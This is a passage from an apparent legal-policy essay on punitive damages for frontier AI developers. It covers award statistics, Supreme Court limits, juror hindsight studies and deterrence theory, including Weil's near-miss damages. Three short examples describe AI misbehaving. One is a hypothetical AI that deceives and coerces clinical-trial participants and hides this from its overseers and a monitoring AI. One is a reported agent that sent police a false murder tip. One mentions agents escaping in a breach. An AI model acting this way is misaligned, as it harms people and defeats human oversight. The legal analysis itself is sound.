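*The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Del Rossi and Viscusi, 2009) lists 100 such awards through 2008. They averaged $3.0 billion, but 73% were below $500 million in 2008 dollars. One verdict, $145 billion against cigarette makers in Florida in 2000, made up more than half of the total. Even among cigarette cases, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages ranged from 0.4 in an Illinois class action to about 43,000 in a suit by a single California smoker. Two states accounted for 27 of the 64 awards in *The Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Viscusi, 2004).

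McMichael and Viscusi conclude that the size of huge punitive awards is about as predictable as the number of deaths in catastrophic floods. This is a fair warning about how bad the worst verdicts can be, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely such a verdict is, because the list includes only cases with huge punitive awards. An equally harmful disaster would be left out if the jury awarded little or nothing in punitive damages. Eisenberg and colleagues cite work finding a significant association between punitive and compensatory damages even among these huge awards.

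In the 2005 survey, parties appealed 29% of the trials with punitive damages, compared with 17% of all trials that plaintiffs won. Most of the 64 awards that Viscusi studied went to appeal. Courts seldom reversed an award outright, but the parties settled many cases without an appeal.

### What courts cut back

In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court set the main constitutional limit on punitive damages, though not as a fixed rule. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be valid, and that when compensatory damages are substantial, a ratio of only 1 "can reach the outermost limit of the due process guarantee." Higher ratios may be valid when a particularly bad act causes only a small economic loss.

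The decision restrained the largest awards. Del Rossi and Viscusi found that their number, total value and ratios all fell afterward. Viscusi and McMichael (2014), in *Shifting the Fat-Tailed Distribution of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, found that the reduction in size was clearest in the upper half of these awards. Studies that McMichael and Viscusi review found that typical awards changed little, which is unsurprising because most were already far below the limit.

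The Supreme Court went further in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the case over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. A jury had awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, and an appeals court had halved it. The justices cut the award to about $500 million, roughly equal to the compensation, and capped the ratio at 1 for such cases under maritime law. Relying partly on the 2006 comparison of judges and juries, they took the median ratio, which was below 1, as a guide to what juries and judges usually consider reasonable. They took the wide spread of ratios as a sign that similar defendants were receiving very different punishments.

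Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010), in *Variability in Punitive Damages*, object to this use of their figures. They argue that the high and variable ratio is a statistical artifact, and that their findings do not support applying the 1:1 limit widely. The 2006 results suggest how the artifact could arise. The formula that best fits the jury trials implies a typical punitive award of about $9,500 when compensation is $10,000, but only about $390,000 when compensation is $1 million. Ratios therefore fall steadily as compensation grows, and they look erratic only when small and large cases are mixed together. The 2005 survey fits this explanation, since median compensation was just $22,000 in trials with ratios above 3.

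The objection weakens the Court's case that juries are unpredictable. But it does little to help plaintiffs with very large losses, because it also suggests that punitive damages in such cases are usually well below compensatory damages.

*Exxon* does not bind courts in ordinary tort cases, and the justices were discussing conduct that was neither malicious nor done mainly for gain. Victims of an AI disaster would argue that a developer who rushed a release to beat a competitor was acting for gain.

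In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), as Del Rossi and Viscusi summarize it, the Supreme Court let juries consider harm to people outside the lawsuit when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but not when setting the amount of punitive damages. Because of that decision, the California smoker's case, which had begun with a $28 billion award, went back for a new trial on punitive damages. Suppose 30 of the 120 families in the convention-center example sue together. The jury could treat all 120 deaths as showing how dangerous the developer's conduct was, but it could not add money to punish the developer for the other 90 deaths. This distinction is hard for jurors to apply, but without it, several juries could each punish the developer for the whole disaster.

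Judges also compare a punitive award with the civil fines for similar misconduct. A developer could argue that, because California's maximum fine is $1 million, it had no warning of a punishment 1,500 times as large. This argument is not very strong, because the framework laws expressly preserve other remedies and small fines are common for dangerous products. Schwartz notes that Eli Lilly paid a $25,000 fine over its drug Oraflex, while a jury in a single wrongful-death case returned a $6 million verdict.

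State legislatures have added their own limits. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, while California has no general cap. Viscusi and McMichael point out in *Taming Blockbuster Punitive Damages* that state caps often contain exceptions and apply only to damages under that state's law. By 2011, more than 30 legislatures had also raised the standard of proof, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy (2011), a consumer advocacy group. *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that caps reduce the size of awards but not the chance of getting one, whereas a lower standard of proof increases both.

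Four states, Louisiana, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington, generally don't allow punitive damages, according to Eisenberg and colleagues. Two frontier developers, Microsoft and Amazon, are based in Washington, but they could still face punitive damages if a court elsewhere applied another state's law.

### Recent verdicts

Two large product verdicts, both of which McMichael and Viscusi use as examples of unpredictability, fared very differently on review. A California jury awarded $450 million in punitive damages over surgical gowns whose defects the sellers had allegedly concealed, and a federal appeals court set that judgment aside in 2020. A Missouri jury awarded more than $4 billion against Johnson & Johnson on claims linking its talcum powder to ovarian cancer. An appeals court cut the punitive damages to about $1.6 billion, alongside about $500 million in compensation, and the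 U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The remaining punitive damages were more than three times the compensation, even though the compensation was itself very large.

The nearest case to AI is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in Electrek.

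The case was before a federal appeals court in July 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply Florida's cap. Florida's attorney general is making these arguments while also suing OpenAI.

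Whether the award exceeds the cap may depend on what the court counts as compensation. The punitive damages are about 4.7 times the $43 million, but if that sum is only Tesla's one-third share of the victims' loss, they are only about 1.5 times the full loss of about $130 million. The same question would arise after an AI-assisted attack, because a jury might assign most of the fault to the attackers. Counting only the developer's share of the loss would then lower the cap on punitive damages.

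Florida legislators also considered a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and to allow punitive damages only in certain situations. It died in committee in March 2026.

Tesla's case concerned a driver-assistance system, not a frontier model. Probably no frontier developer has yet paid punitive damages over something its model did. Lawsuits over such models are recent, and these cases move slowly. The Tesla jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash.

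### The limits applied to $1.5 billion

In the convention-center example, the developer owes $1.5 billion in compensation. The table shows what punitive damages could be added under different rules.

| Rule | Punitive ratio | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the single-digit range in *State Farm* | 9 | $13.5 billion |
| Florida's general cap | 3 | $4.5 billion |
| *Exxon*, and the lower ratio *State Farm* suggests for large awards | 1 | $1.5 billion |
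| Median jury award in the 2006 study (not a legal limit) | 0.62 | $0.93 billion |
| Punitive-damages shield | 0 | Nothing |

A judge would probably find $13.5 billion far too high. But after the talc case, it isn't safe to assume that $1.5 billion is the most that could survive review. An award of two or three times compensation might stand if people had died and the developer had hidden what it knew.

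McMichael and Viscusi would replace the present test with a fixed limit of 3 on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, except when someone is killed or injured. In those cases, total damages would depend on the value of a statistical life, which economists use to measure the benefit of preventing one death. At about $13 million per death, close to the figures federal agencies use, the total for 120 deaths would be about $1.6 billion. Compensatory damages in the example are already almost that high, so the developer would owe almost nothing in punitive damages, whether or not it had followed its framework.

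A legislature mainly worried about enormous verdicts could cap punitive damages at the amount of compensation, so that a developer would know a jury could at most double what it owed. A cap would not make it easier to predict whether the jury would punish the developer at all, whereas a shield could, at least when the developer's compliance was beyond dispute. But a cap would still let a jury punish the developer in the case of the biologists' memo, which a shield based on compliance alone would not.

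## How jurors treat companies that analyzed a risk in advance

A safety framework records that a developer foresaw a possible catastrophe and decided how much of the risk to accept. If jurors punish companies for analyzing risks in advance, developers have a reason to write less down, and a shield from punitive damages would weaken that reason. The belief that jurors do this comes largely from a 1970s lawsuit over the Ford Pinto.

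### The Pinto case

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and burst into flames when a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died within days, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with disfiguring burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, about 50 times the compensation. The trial judge made him choose between a new trial and $3.5 million in punitive damages, about 1.4 times the compensation. The California Court of Appeal upheld the lower figure in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

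Many people know the Ford Pinto case for a company memo that put a price on human life. According to Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), a design change would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. Valued at $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, these losses came to $49.5 million. The change would cost $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had waited eight years to improve the Pinto because, by its cost-benefit analysis, acting sooner wouldn't be profitable.

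Gary Schwartz, a UCLA law professor, corrected this account in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to the summary of his article in Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘Ford’*, the memo covered American cars in general, dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and did not consider what Ford might owe in lawsuits. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) explains that Ford prepared the memo in anticipation of a federal safety rule.

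Viscusi also writes that the plaintiffs used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But the appeals court relied on other evidence to explain why Ford deserved punishment. Ford had seen Pinto fuel tanks tear open in crash tests at 21 miles per hour. For $15.30 per car, it could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit Gray. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top management knew about the danger and the cheap fixes and went ahead to save money. In April 1971, managers had discussed a report on how much Ford would save by delaying the fixes.

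The court objected to Ford "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits," so the weighing itself counted against the company. But Ford had also sold the car unchanged after it failed Ford's tests. A developer that released a model without safeguards after it failed a safety test would be in a similar position, unlike a developer whose model passed.

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a drunk driver rear-ended a Chevrolet Malibu and six people suffered severe burns. The plaintiffs had a 1973 analysis in which engineer Edward Ivey valued each death at $200,000 and put the cost of fire deaths at $2.40 per GM vehicle on the road. They said GM could have moved the fuel tank for $8.59. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

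Viscusi, an economist who wants companies to do more of this analysis, thinks GM's real mistake was using numbers that were much too small. At $7 million per life, moving the tank would have been worth $77 per car. That comparison ignores inflation since 1973, but GM's figure would still be far too low after adjusting for it. Because GM's analysis was unsound, the verdict is poor evidence that juries punish sound analysis. A list of such verdicts also leaves out companies that weighed a risk carefully and never faced a punitive award.

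### Experiments with cost-benefit analysis

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested how jurors respond to better analysis by giving 489 people eligible for jury duty different versions of a case about deaths from a car's electrical system. A safer design would have prevented about ten deaths at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per car and $4 million per life saved. In every version, the courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and the company had changed its later designs. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. A follow-up study added 206 people and two more versions.

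| What the company did | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company said it never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, plus an account of the good that earlier analyses had done (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

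The company that used the regulator's figure most resembles a developer that follows an official standard. Federal road-safety officials valued a life at $3 million when they wrote safety rules, so they would not have considered a design worth adopting at $4 million per life saved. The median award against this company was still ten times the award against the company that did no analysis. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure anchored jurors, and that those who wanted the company to take safety more seriously felt they had to name a larger number.

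But the companies also differed in what they knew. Participants read that the company without an analysis did not believe the risk was significant, whereas a company that has put a dollar value on expected deaths knows to expect some. Jurors are supposed to punish conscious disregard more than ignorance, so the rise from $1 million to $3.5 million may partly reflect jurors applying the law as intended. The rise to $10 million is harder to defend, since that company valued lives almost four times as highly as the one facing $3.5 million.

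Viscusi attributed the results to hindsight. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the findings but doubted that explanation, because everyone in the experiment knew about the accident and only the company's reasoning varied. MacCoun suggests that risk analysts and ordinary people may instead have conflicting values. If jurors think it wrong to trade lives for money at all, a more accurate calculation won't persuade them.

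Frontier frameworks should provoke less of this reaction than the carmakers' memos did. They describe dangerous abilities and how the developer will respond to them without putting a dollar value on anyone's life, so jurors have no such figure to exceed. Internal messages about launch dates are a greater danger to the developer. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield*, a Georgia case over a death in a burning Mustang, the jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages after seeing memos about how much Ford would save by delaying fuel-system improvements. One document called a $2 million cost difference "marginal." Viscusi points out that the word means "additional" to an economist, but it must have sounded like "trivial" to the jury.

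Participants in the last row of the table read that similar analyses had led the company to reinforce its doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. The median award fell back to $1 million. The drop from 85% to 76% could be due to chance, because only about a hundred people read that version. Still, a developer that could show it had delayed releases because of its framework would probably do much better with a jury than one whose framework had never changed a decision.

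These versions show how jurors react to a company's reasons for accepting a risk, but they did not differ in whether the company had met a safety standard. Jurors in a case against a developer that followed its framework would hear about its compliance as well as its reasons.

### Judging a risk after the accident

People who know how something turned out tend to think they would have seen it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) tested whether this bias affects punitive damages. Jury-eligible citizens watched a video about a railroad that federal officials had ordered to stop running trains on a hazardous stretch of track. A third of them heard nothing about an accident and decided whether the railroad should have to obey the order. The others learned that the railroad had kept running trains, which was legal because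 the order had not taken effect, and that an accident had damaged a river. They decided whether the railroad should owe punitive damages.

*What Juries Can't Do Well*, by Hastie and Viscusi, compares 277 mock jurors with 95 state judges. The share of jurors who decided against the railroad rose from 33% before the accident to 67% after it, while the share of judges rose only from 15% to 25%. Exxon, which was then fighting the $5 billion Valdez verdict, paid for part of the research.

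The jump from 33% to 67% does not measure hindsight alone, because the two groups answered different questions. Someone could want trains to keep running and still think the railroad was reckless to ignore a federal warning. Both groups also estimated how likely an accident was, which is a better measure. The average estimate was nearly twice as high among people who knew about the accident, for judges as well as jurors.

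Judges seem to have been more cautious about punishing based on those beliefs. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million, and the accident did $24 million in damage. No judge awarded punitive damages if their own estimate of the risk made the repair worth 3.6 times its cost or less. About half of the judges whose estimates made it worth more than that awarded them.

Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that the study failed to justify changing the jury's role, partly because its participants never deliberated. MacCoun adds that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, concede that the lack of deliberation calls for caution, but they read other research as showing that discussion rarely corrects a strong bias. Having judges decide instead may not fully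 solve the problem either. An experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found that judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case thought the harm more foreseeable, and found negligence more often, than judges who did not.

Hindsight would hurt the developer most in the first version of the convention-center attack, where nobody had noticed the gap in the developer's test. After 120 deaths, the gap would look obvious, and jurors might wrongly conclude that the developer had known about it. This risk is the best argument for a shield in the experimental research. The argument is much weaker when staff biologists described the gap in a memo before the release, because the memo proves that people saw the danger at the time.

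### Agreement on blame, disagreement on money

Jurors who agree about how badly a company behaved may still disagree widely about what it should pay. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, asked people eligible for jury duty to judge a set of personal injury cases. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a less technical account of the same survey, reports 899 participants. People largely agreed on how outrageous each company's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be. Their dollar awards varied far more, because a dollar scale has no upper limit and people with the same opinion can translate it into very different sums. Awards were also much larger when the plaintiff had suffered more or the company was bigger, so a large frontier developer could face especially large awards after a catastrophe.

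Awards in real trials can vary just as much. *Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two identical suits against BMW, argued before the same judge in the same Alabama court. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing.

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied how discussion affects awards, using more than 500 mock juries drawn from over 3,000 citizens. Juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of what their members had favored beforehand, and deliberation made awards even less predictable. The researchers think arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. When juries rated severity on a scale instead, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. Deliberation might therefore help a developer whose conduct most jurors thought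 only slightly blameworthy, provided they did not have to name a sum.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger to developers. Participants read or watched a summary instead of weeks of evidence, and their awards were hypothetical. Between 76% and 92% of Viscusi's participants favored punitive damages, depending on the version, but in the 2005 survey of real trials, only about 30% of winning plaintiffs who asked for punitive damages got them. Judges also reduce or overturn some awards. One cut the Pinto award by 97%, and a Texas court threw out punitive damages over a Ford seatbelt part because the part was consistent with designs that federal regulators had found acceptable.

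### Whether developers would write less down

The argument for a shield assumes that jurors punish companies more heavily for having analyzed a risk, that companies learn this and keep fewer or vaguer records, and that worse records lead them to miss dangers that then hurt people. A shield would prevent this by letting developers write frankly without fear of punitive damages.

The experiments only partly support the first step. Analysis raised the size of awards but, according to Viscusi's 2015 account, not how often jurors made them, although the abstract of the 2000 working paper says it raised both. 85% of participants also wanted to punish the company that did no analysis.

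GM offers some evidence for the later steps. In 2014 it recalled cars with faulty ignition switches, a defect that by its own count had killed at least thirteen people. GM had instructed staff in a memo to keep words such as "defect," "dangerous," "safety," "deathtrap" and "powder keg" out of their reports. The phrase "powder keg" had embarrassed Riegel Textile years earlier in the flammable pajamas case. GM officials had classified the switch problem as a matter of convenience. Viscusi values the thirteen lives at $9.1 million each, or $118 million in total, more than the roughly $100 million that the recall would have cost. He suspects that GM learned from earlier verdicts to avoid frank discussion, but concedes that the causal link is unknown.

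Frontier developers are less free to stay silent than GM was, because new state laws require the largest ones to publish a framework. But a developer can comply with vague language, and the laws don't require a worried biologist to put a warning in writing. Fear of punitive damages would therefore do the most harm by discouraging candid internal records, which matter more than the published framework for catching dangers and proving what leaders knew.

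A shield would remove only some of that fear. The developer would still owe compensation, and the same internal messages could help prove that it was negligent, so its lawyers would still have good reason to urge employees to be careful about what they write. A shield that depends on compliance also discourages developers from promising more than they must, so it could make published frameworks vaguer while making internal discussion franker.

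### Narrower remedies

Lawmakers could protect safety analysis without barring punitive damages. In 1993 Paul Taylor, then a law student, noticed that a company can avoid punitive damages by not learning about a danger, since plaintiffs must usually prove that it knew. In *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*, he proposed that companies be allowed to withhold safety-test data from plaintiffs who seek punitive damages. This would encourage testing, but it would protect too much, because the executive who released a model after it scored 68 could keep the score from the jury, as could a developer that had broken its framework.

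Viscusi's more careful proposal would let a company cite its risk analysis in its defense, but bar plaintiffs from introducing it on their own, if the analysis followed federal methods and used the Transportation Department's value for a life. The company would lose this protection if it rejected a safety measure that its analysis showed was worth the cost. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that ran a test designed by outsiders and acted on the result, but not one that ignored a bad score. Such a rule would need an accepted outside method, which the state framework laws don't provide.

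A judge could also tell jurors that testing for a danger is not evidence of indifference to it, and that they must consider only what the developer knew before the attack. This would be easy, but it may not work well. MacCoun cites some evidence that a defense lawyer's closing argument can reduce hindsight bias, but Hastie and Viscusi doubt that warnings help when jurors are judging recklessness. Sunstein and colleagues found that mock jurors tended to ignore judges' instructions. The participants who heard what earlier analyses had achieved were more lenient, so a concrete account of how the framework had changed the developer's decisions may help more than a general warning.

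If the trial were split, the jury would decide whether the developer was liable and how much compensation it owed before hearing evidence relevant only to punishment. In the GM case, jurors reportedly based the $4.8 billion on the company's advertising spending and annual profit. A court could keep such figures out until the jury had decided whether GM deserved punishment. But splitting the trial can't keep the framework or the test results out of the first stage of a negligence case, because they bear on whether the developer took reasonable care.

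If the main worry is erratic amounts, a legislature could let the jury decide whether the developer deserves punishment and how severe it should be, and have the judge set the sum. Kahneman and colleagues favor reforms that build on what juries do well, and their participants agreed far more about severity than about dollars. In the case of the biologists' memo, the jury could still condemn the decision to release the model, but the amount the developer owed would no longer depend on jurors' guesses.

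## Whether punitive damages deter catastrophic risk-taking

Courts award punitive damages to deter wrongdoing as well as to punish it, so a shield that treated developers fairly could still be a mistake if it made them less careful. According to economists, whether extra damages make companies safer depends on how often companies escape paying for the harm they cause. This account assumes that companies could pay if caught, but a developer could not pay for the harm from a large enough AI disaster.

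### Wrongdoers who escape

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to prevent that harm. Its incentive is weaker if victims can't tell who hurt them, or never sue. *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) therefore argues that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

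Let H be the harm and p the chance that a court will make the wrongdoer pay. Total damages should be H/p, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), because a wrongdoer who pays H/p with probability p expects to pay H. Compensatory damages are H, so punitive damages should be H/p − H.

Suppose a model causes $1 billion in harm and the developer has a 1/4 chance of having to pay damages. Total damages should be $4 billion, of which $3 billion is punitive. Without the punitive part, the developer would expect to pay only $250 million for $1 billion of harm. It would save money by skipping any precaution that cost more than a quarter of the harm it prevented.

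When a firm is certain to be held liable for the harm it causes (p = 1), the formula gives no punitive damages. Shavell would impose them on a firm that dumps toxic waste at night, but not on one that causes harm in plain view.

AI could cause both conspicuous harms and harms that are hard to detect. A poisoning that killed 120 people would bring a huge investigation, and the attackers' conversations with the model might well survive on the developer's servers. Smaller harms are easier to miss. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its research agents had tried to fill out visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. According to Kahn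 (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, the company seems to have discovered this only recently, months after it happened, while reviewing its logs. By the economists' rule, punitive damages are most useful for harms like these and least useful for the conspicuous disasters that frameworks address.

But p may be well below 1 even in a conspicuous disaster. Victims still have to prove causation and usually negligence, and judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they think full liability would be unfair.

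Blame hardly matters under this rule. Calandrillo (2012) would impose punitive damages on defendants who did nothing egregious if they had escaped liability before, and objects to huge awards for conduct that was merely offensive. Present law does nearly the opposite. A supporter of a shield can fairly cite this work against punishing a developer whose role in the harm is obvious. But the work doesn't support a shield that depends on compliance, because a developer could follow its framework fully and still have a 75% chance of escaping liability.

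Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages against a company punish the right people, because the employees at fault often suffer no more than they otherwise would, while shareholders and customers bear the cost. This objection applies to punishing any company, whether or not it followed its safety framework.

### Disasters larger than the developer

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

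Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Safeguards costing $3 billion would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the benefit to society would exceed the cost. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so its expected liability would fall only from $500 million to $250 million, which is much less than the safeguards would cost it.

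Punitive damages for the catastrophe itself would not add any deterrence. If a jury added $2 trillion to the $1 trillion in compensation, the victims would still collect at most $50 billion. Making liability depend on negligence does not help either. Even if the safeguards freed the developer from all liability, they would save it only $500 million.

A larger developer has more to lose. The table assumes that victims could collect everything the developer is worth.

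| Developer's worth | Expected liability saved by the safeguards | Worth $3 billion to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $250 million | No |
| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | No |
| $600 billion | $3 billion | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that OpenAI reached a valuation of $300 billion in March 2025, and that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were each worth more than $1 trillion. But a company's shares would probably collapse after it caused a trillion-dollar disaster, and much of that wealth would be gone before the victims could collect it. The threat of compensatory damages alone may therefore give the richest developers less reason to buy safeguards than their valuations suggest.

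Many disasters would cause large losses that the developer could still afford to pay for. The developer in the convention-center example owes $1.5 billion in compensation, and a company worth $50 billion could pay that twice. The threat of another $1.5 billion in punitive damages would make it more careful, and a shield would remove that threat. Even a shield limited to catastrophes, as the state framework laws define them, would cover many disasters of this size.

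### Weil's near-miss damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a much larger danger. Developers could never cover the damages from a catastrophe after it happened, so courts would charge them for that risk after a smaller accident, when they can still pay.

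In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages.

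That $2 billion is enough only if a system that risky was certain to have an accident of this kind. If the chance was one in five, the developer would have expected to pay $400 million, and the jury would have to award $10 billion to raise that expected payment to $2 billion. Dividing the $2 billion by the chance of a revealing accident follows Polinsky and Shavell's rule, which divides by the chance of being caught.

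Victims of the trillion-dollar disaster could not collect $950 billion of their losses from the developer worth $50 billion, and 1% of that shortfall is $9.5 billion. If there is a 20% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the risk, punitive damages for each such accident must be $47.5 billion. If the accident cost $100 million, the punitive ratio would be 475 to 1.

In theory, an award of that size would give the developer the right incentive. The safeguards would halve the uncovered harm to $4.75 billion, which would also halve the award a jury should make after a smaller accident. The developer's expected punitive damages would fall by $4.75 billion. With the $250 million it already saved, its total savings would be $5 billion, equal to society's gain, so it would buy the safeguards.

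Punitive damages for smaller accidents deter catastrophic risk-taking only if preventing those accidents also makes a catastrophe less likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he would put more of the punitive damages on accidents of that kind. Otherwise, a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

American courts would not currently uphold such an award. The usual single-digit limit on punitive ratios would allow at most $900 million on a $100 million loss, less than 2% of the calculated amount. Most of the award would be for risks to people outside the lawsuit, which *Philip Morris* does not allow, and courts would have to grant it without the malice or recklessness they now require. Weil concedes that these barriers are formidable, but argues that state courts could drop that requirement on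 their own and that some precedents support high ratios.

A punitive-damages shield would conflict with this plan. Weil wants to charge developers for the risk they create, however well they behaved, so a developer that followed its framework would still have to pay. With a shield, that developer would again pay nothing for the $9.5 billion. A shield passed today would remove little of this deterrence, since no court awards near-miss damages. But it would stop state courts from developing them, and a legislature that wanted to keep that possibility open would have to write an exception.

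The Hugging Face breach may be the closest example so far of the accident Weil has in mind, since it is easy to imagine the escaped agents doing far more damage elsewhere. It also shows how hard punitive damages would be to calculate, because a jury would have to estimate how likely those agents were to cause a catastrophe, and experts would disagree by factors of ten or more.

### Whether juries could price the risk

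Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that courts' estimates would be improvised, vary widely and miss much of the available information. Developers would then learn so little about what to fix that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Trout also thinks that accidents that reveal a larger risk may be hard to find, and that near-miss damages may violate the Due Process Clause.

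Weil answers some of this by arguing that regulators and philanthropists also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, before deciding how much safety is worth buying. A jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it has information that a regulator writing rules in advance does not. In the AXRP interview, Weil adds that juries needn't be accurate, because developers respond to the award they expect. Large errors therefore do little harm if juries are as likely to go too high as too low.

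The point about errors is weaker than it looks, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Awards that are too high therefore don't fully make up for awards that are too low. Suppose half of juries would award $20 billion and the other half $75 billion. The average award is $47.5 billion, as the calculation requires, but a developer worth $50 billion would pay either $20 billion or $50 billion, an average of $35 billion. If the chance of a revealing accident is below about 19%, even the correct award would be more than the developer is worth.

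The plan also needs small accidents to happen first. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that near-miss damages would not deter a risk that gives no such warning. These damages also require someone who can sue. The police flagged the Anthropic agent's false tip as spam and never investigated it, so the incident was a warning but left no victim to bring a case. Engineers may learn a lot from such incidents, but the incidents would not lead to punitive damages.

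### Regulation, fees and overconfident developers

Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely mainly on regulation and give tort law a smaller role. Besides harms that exceed a company's assets, they worry about a form of the winner's curse. The companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of damages does little to deter a company that doesn't expect to cause harm. They also point out that tort law develops slowly, since most cases settle and the rest can take years.

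Weil proposes legislation to address both points. A statute could announce the rules before the first disaster and require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An overconfident developer would then have to convince an insurer, or investors willing to put up the money themselves, before deploying the model.

Trout proposes charging developers before anyone is hurt. Those training models above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disaster, and the government would act as insurer. This resembles a corrective tax, which Shavell recommends considering when companies can't pay for the harm they may cause. A company with $100,000 can't pay for $1 million in pollution damage, but if the chance of that damage is 1%, it can pay a $10,000 tax. The developer in the trillion-dollar example could likewise pay $9.5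 billion up front for the uncovered risk, and would owe half as much if it added the safeguards.

Trout would set the fee by surveying independent experts and the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay respondents whose answers were more common than the group had predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout admits that the method needs more testing. Even honest respondents may all be wrong about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

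Weil thinks taxes suit problems like carbon emissions, where a regulator can measure how much each company adds to the risk, and that AI is too opaque for this. Weil seems right for now, though a jury choosing between estimates of 0.2% and 0.02% would have much the same trouble. The fee has practical advantages over near-miss damages because the developer pays without waiting for a warning accident and limits on punitive ratios don't apply. A fee could also coexist with a punitive-damages shield, because it would not be a form of damages.

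### The argument for strict liability

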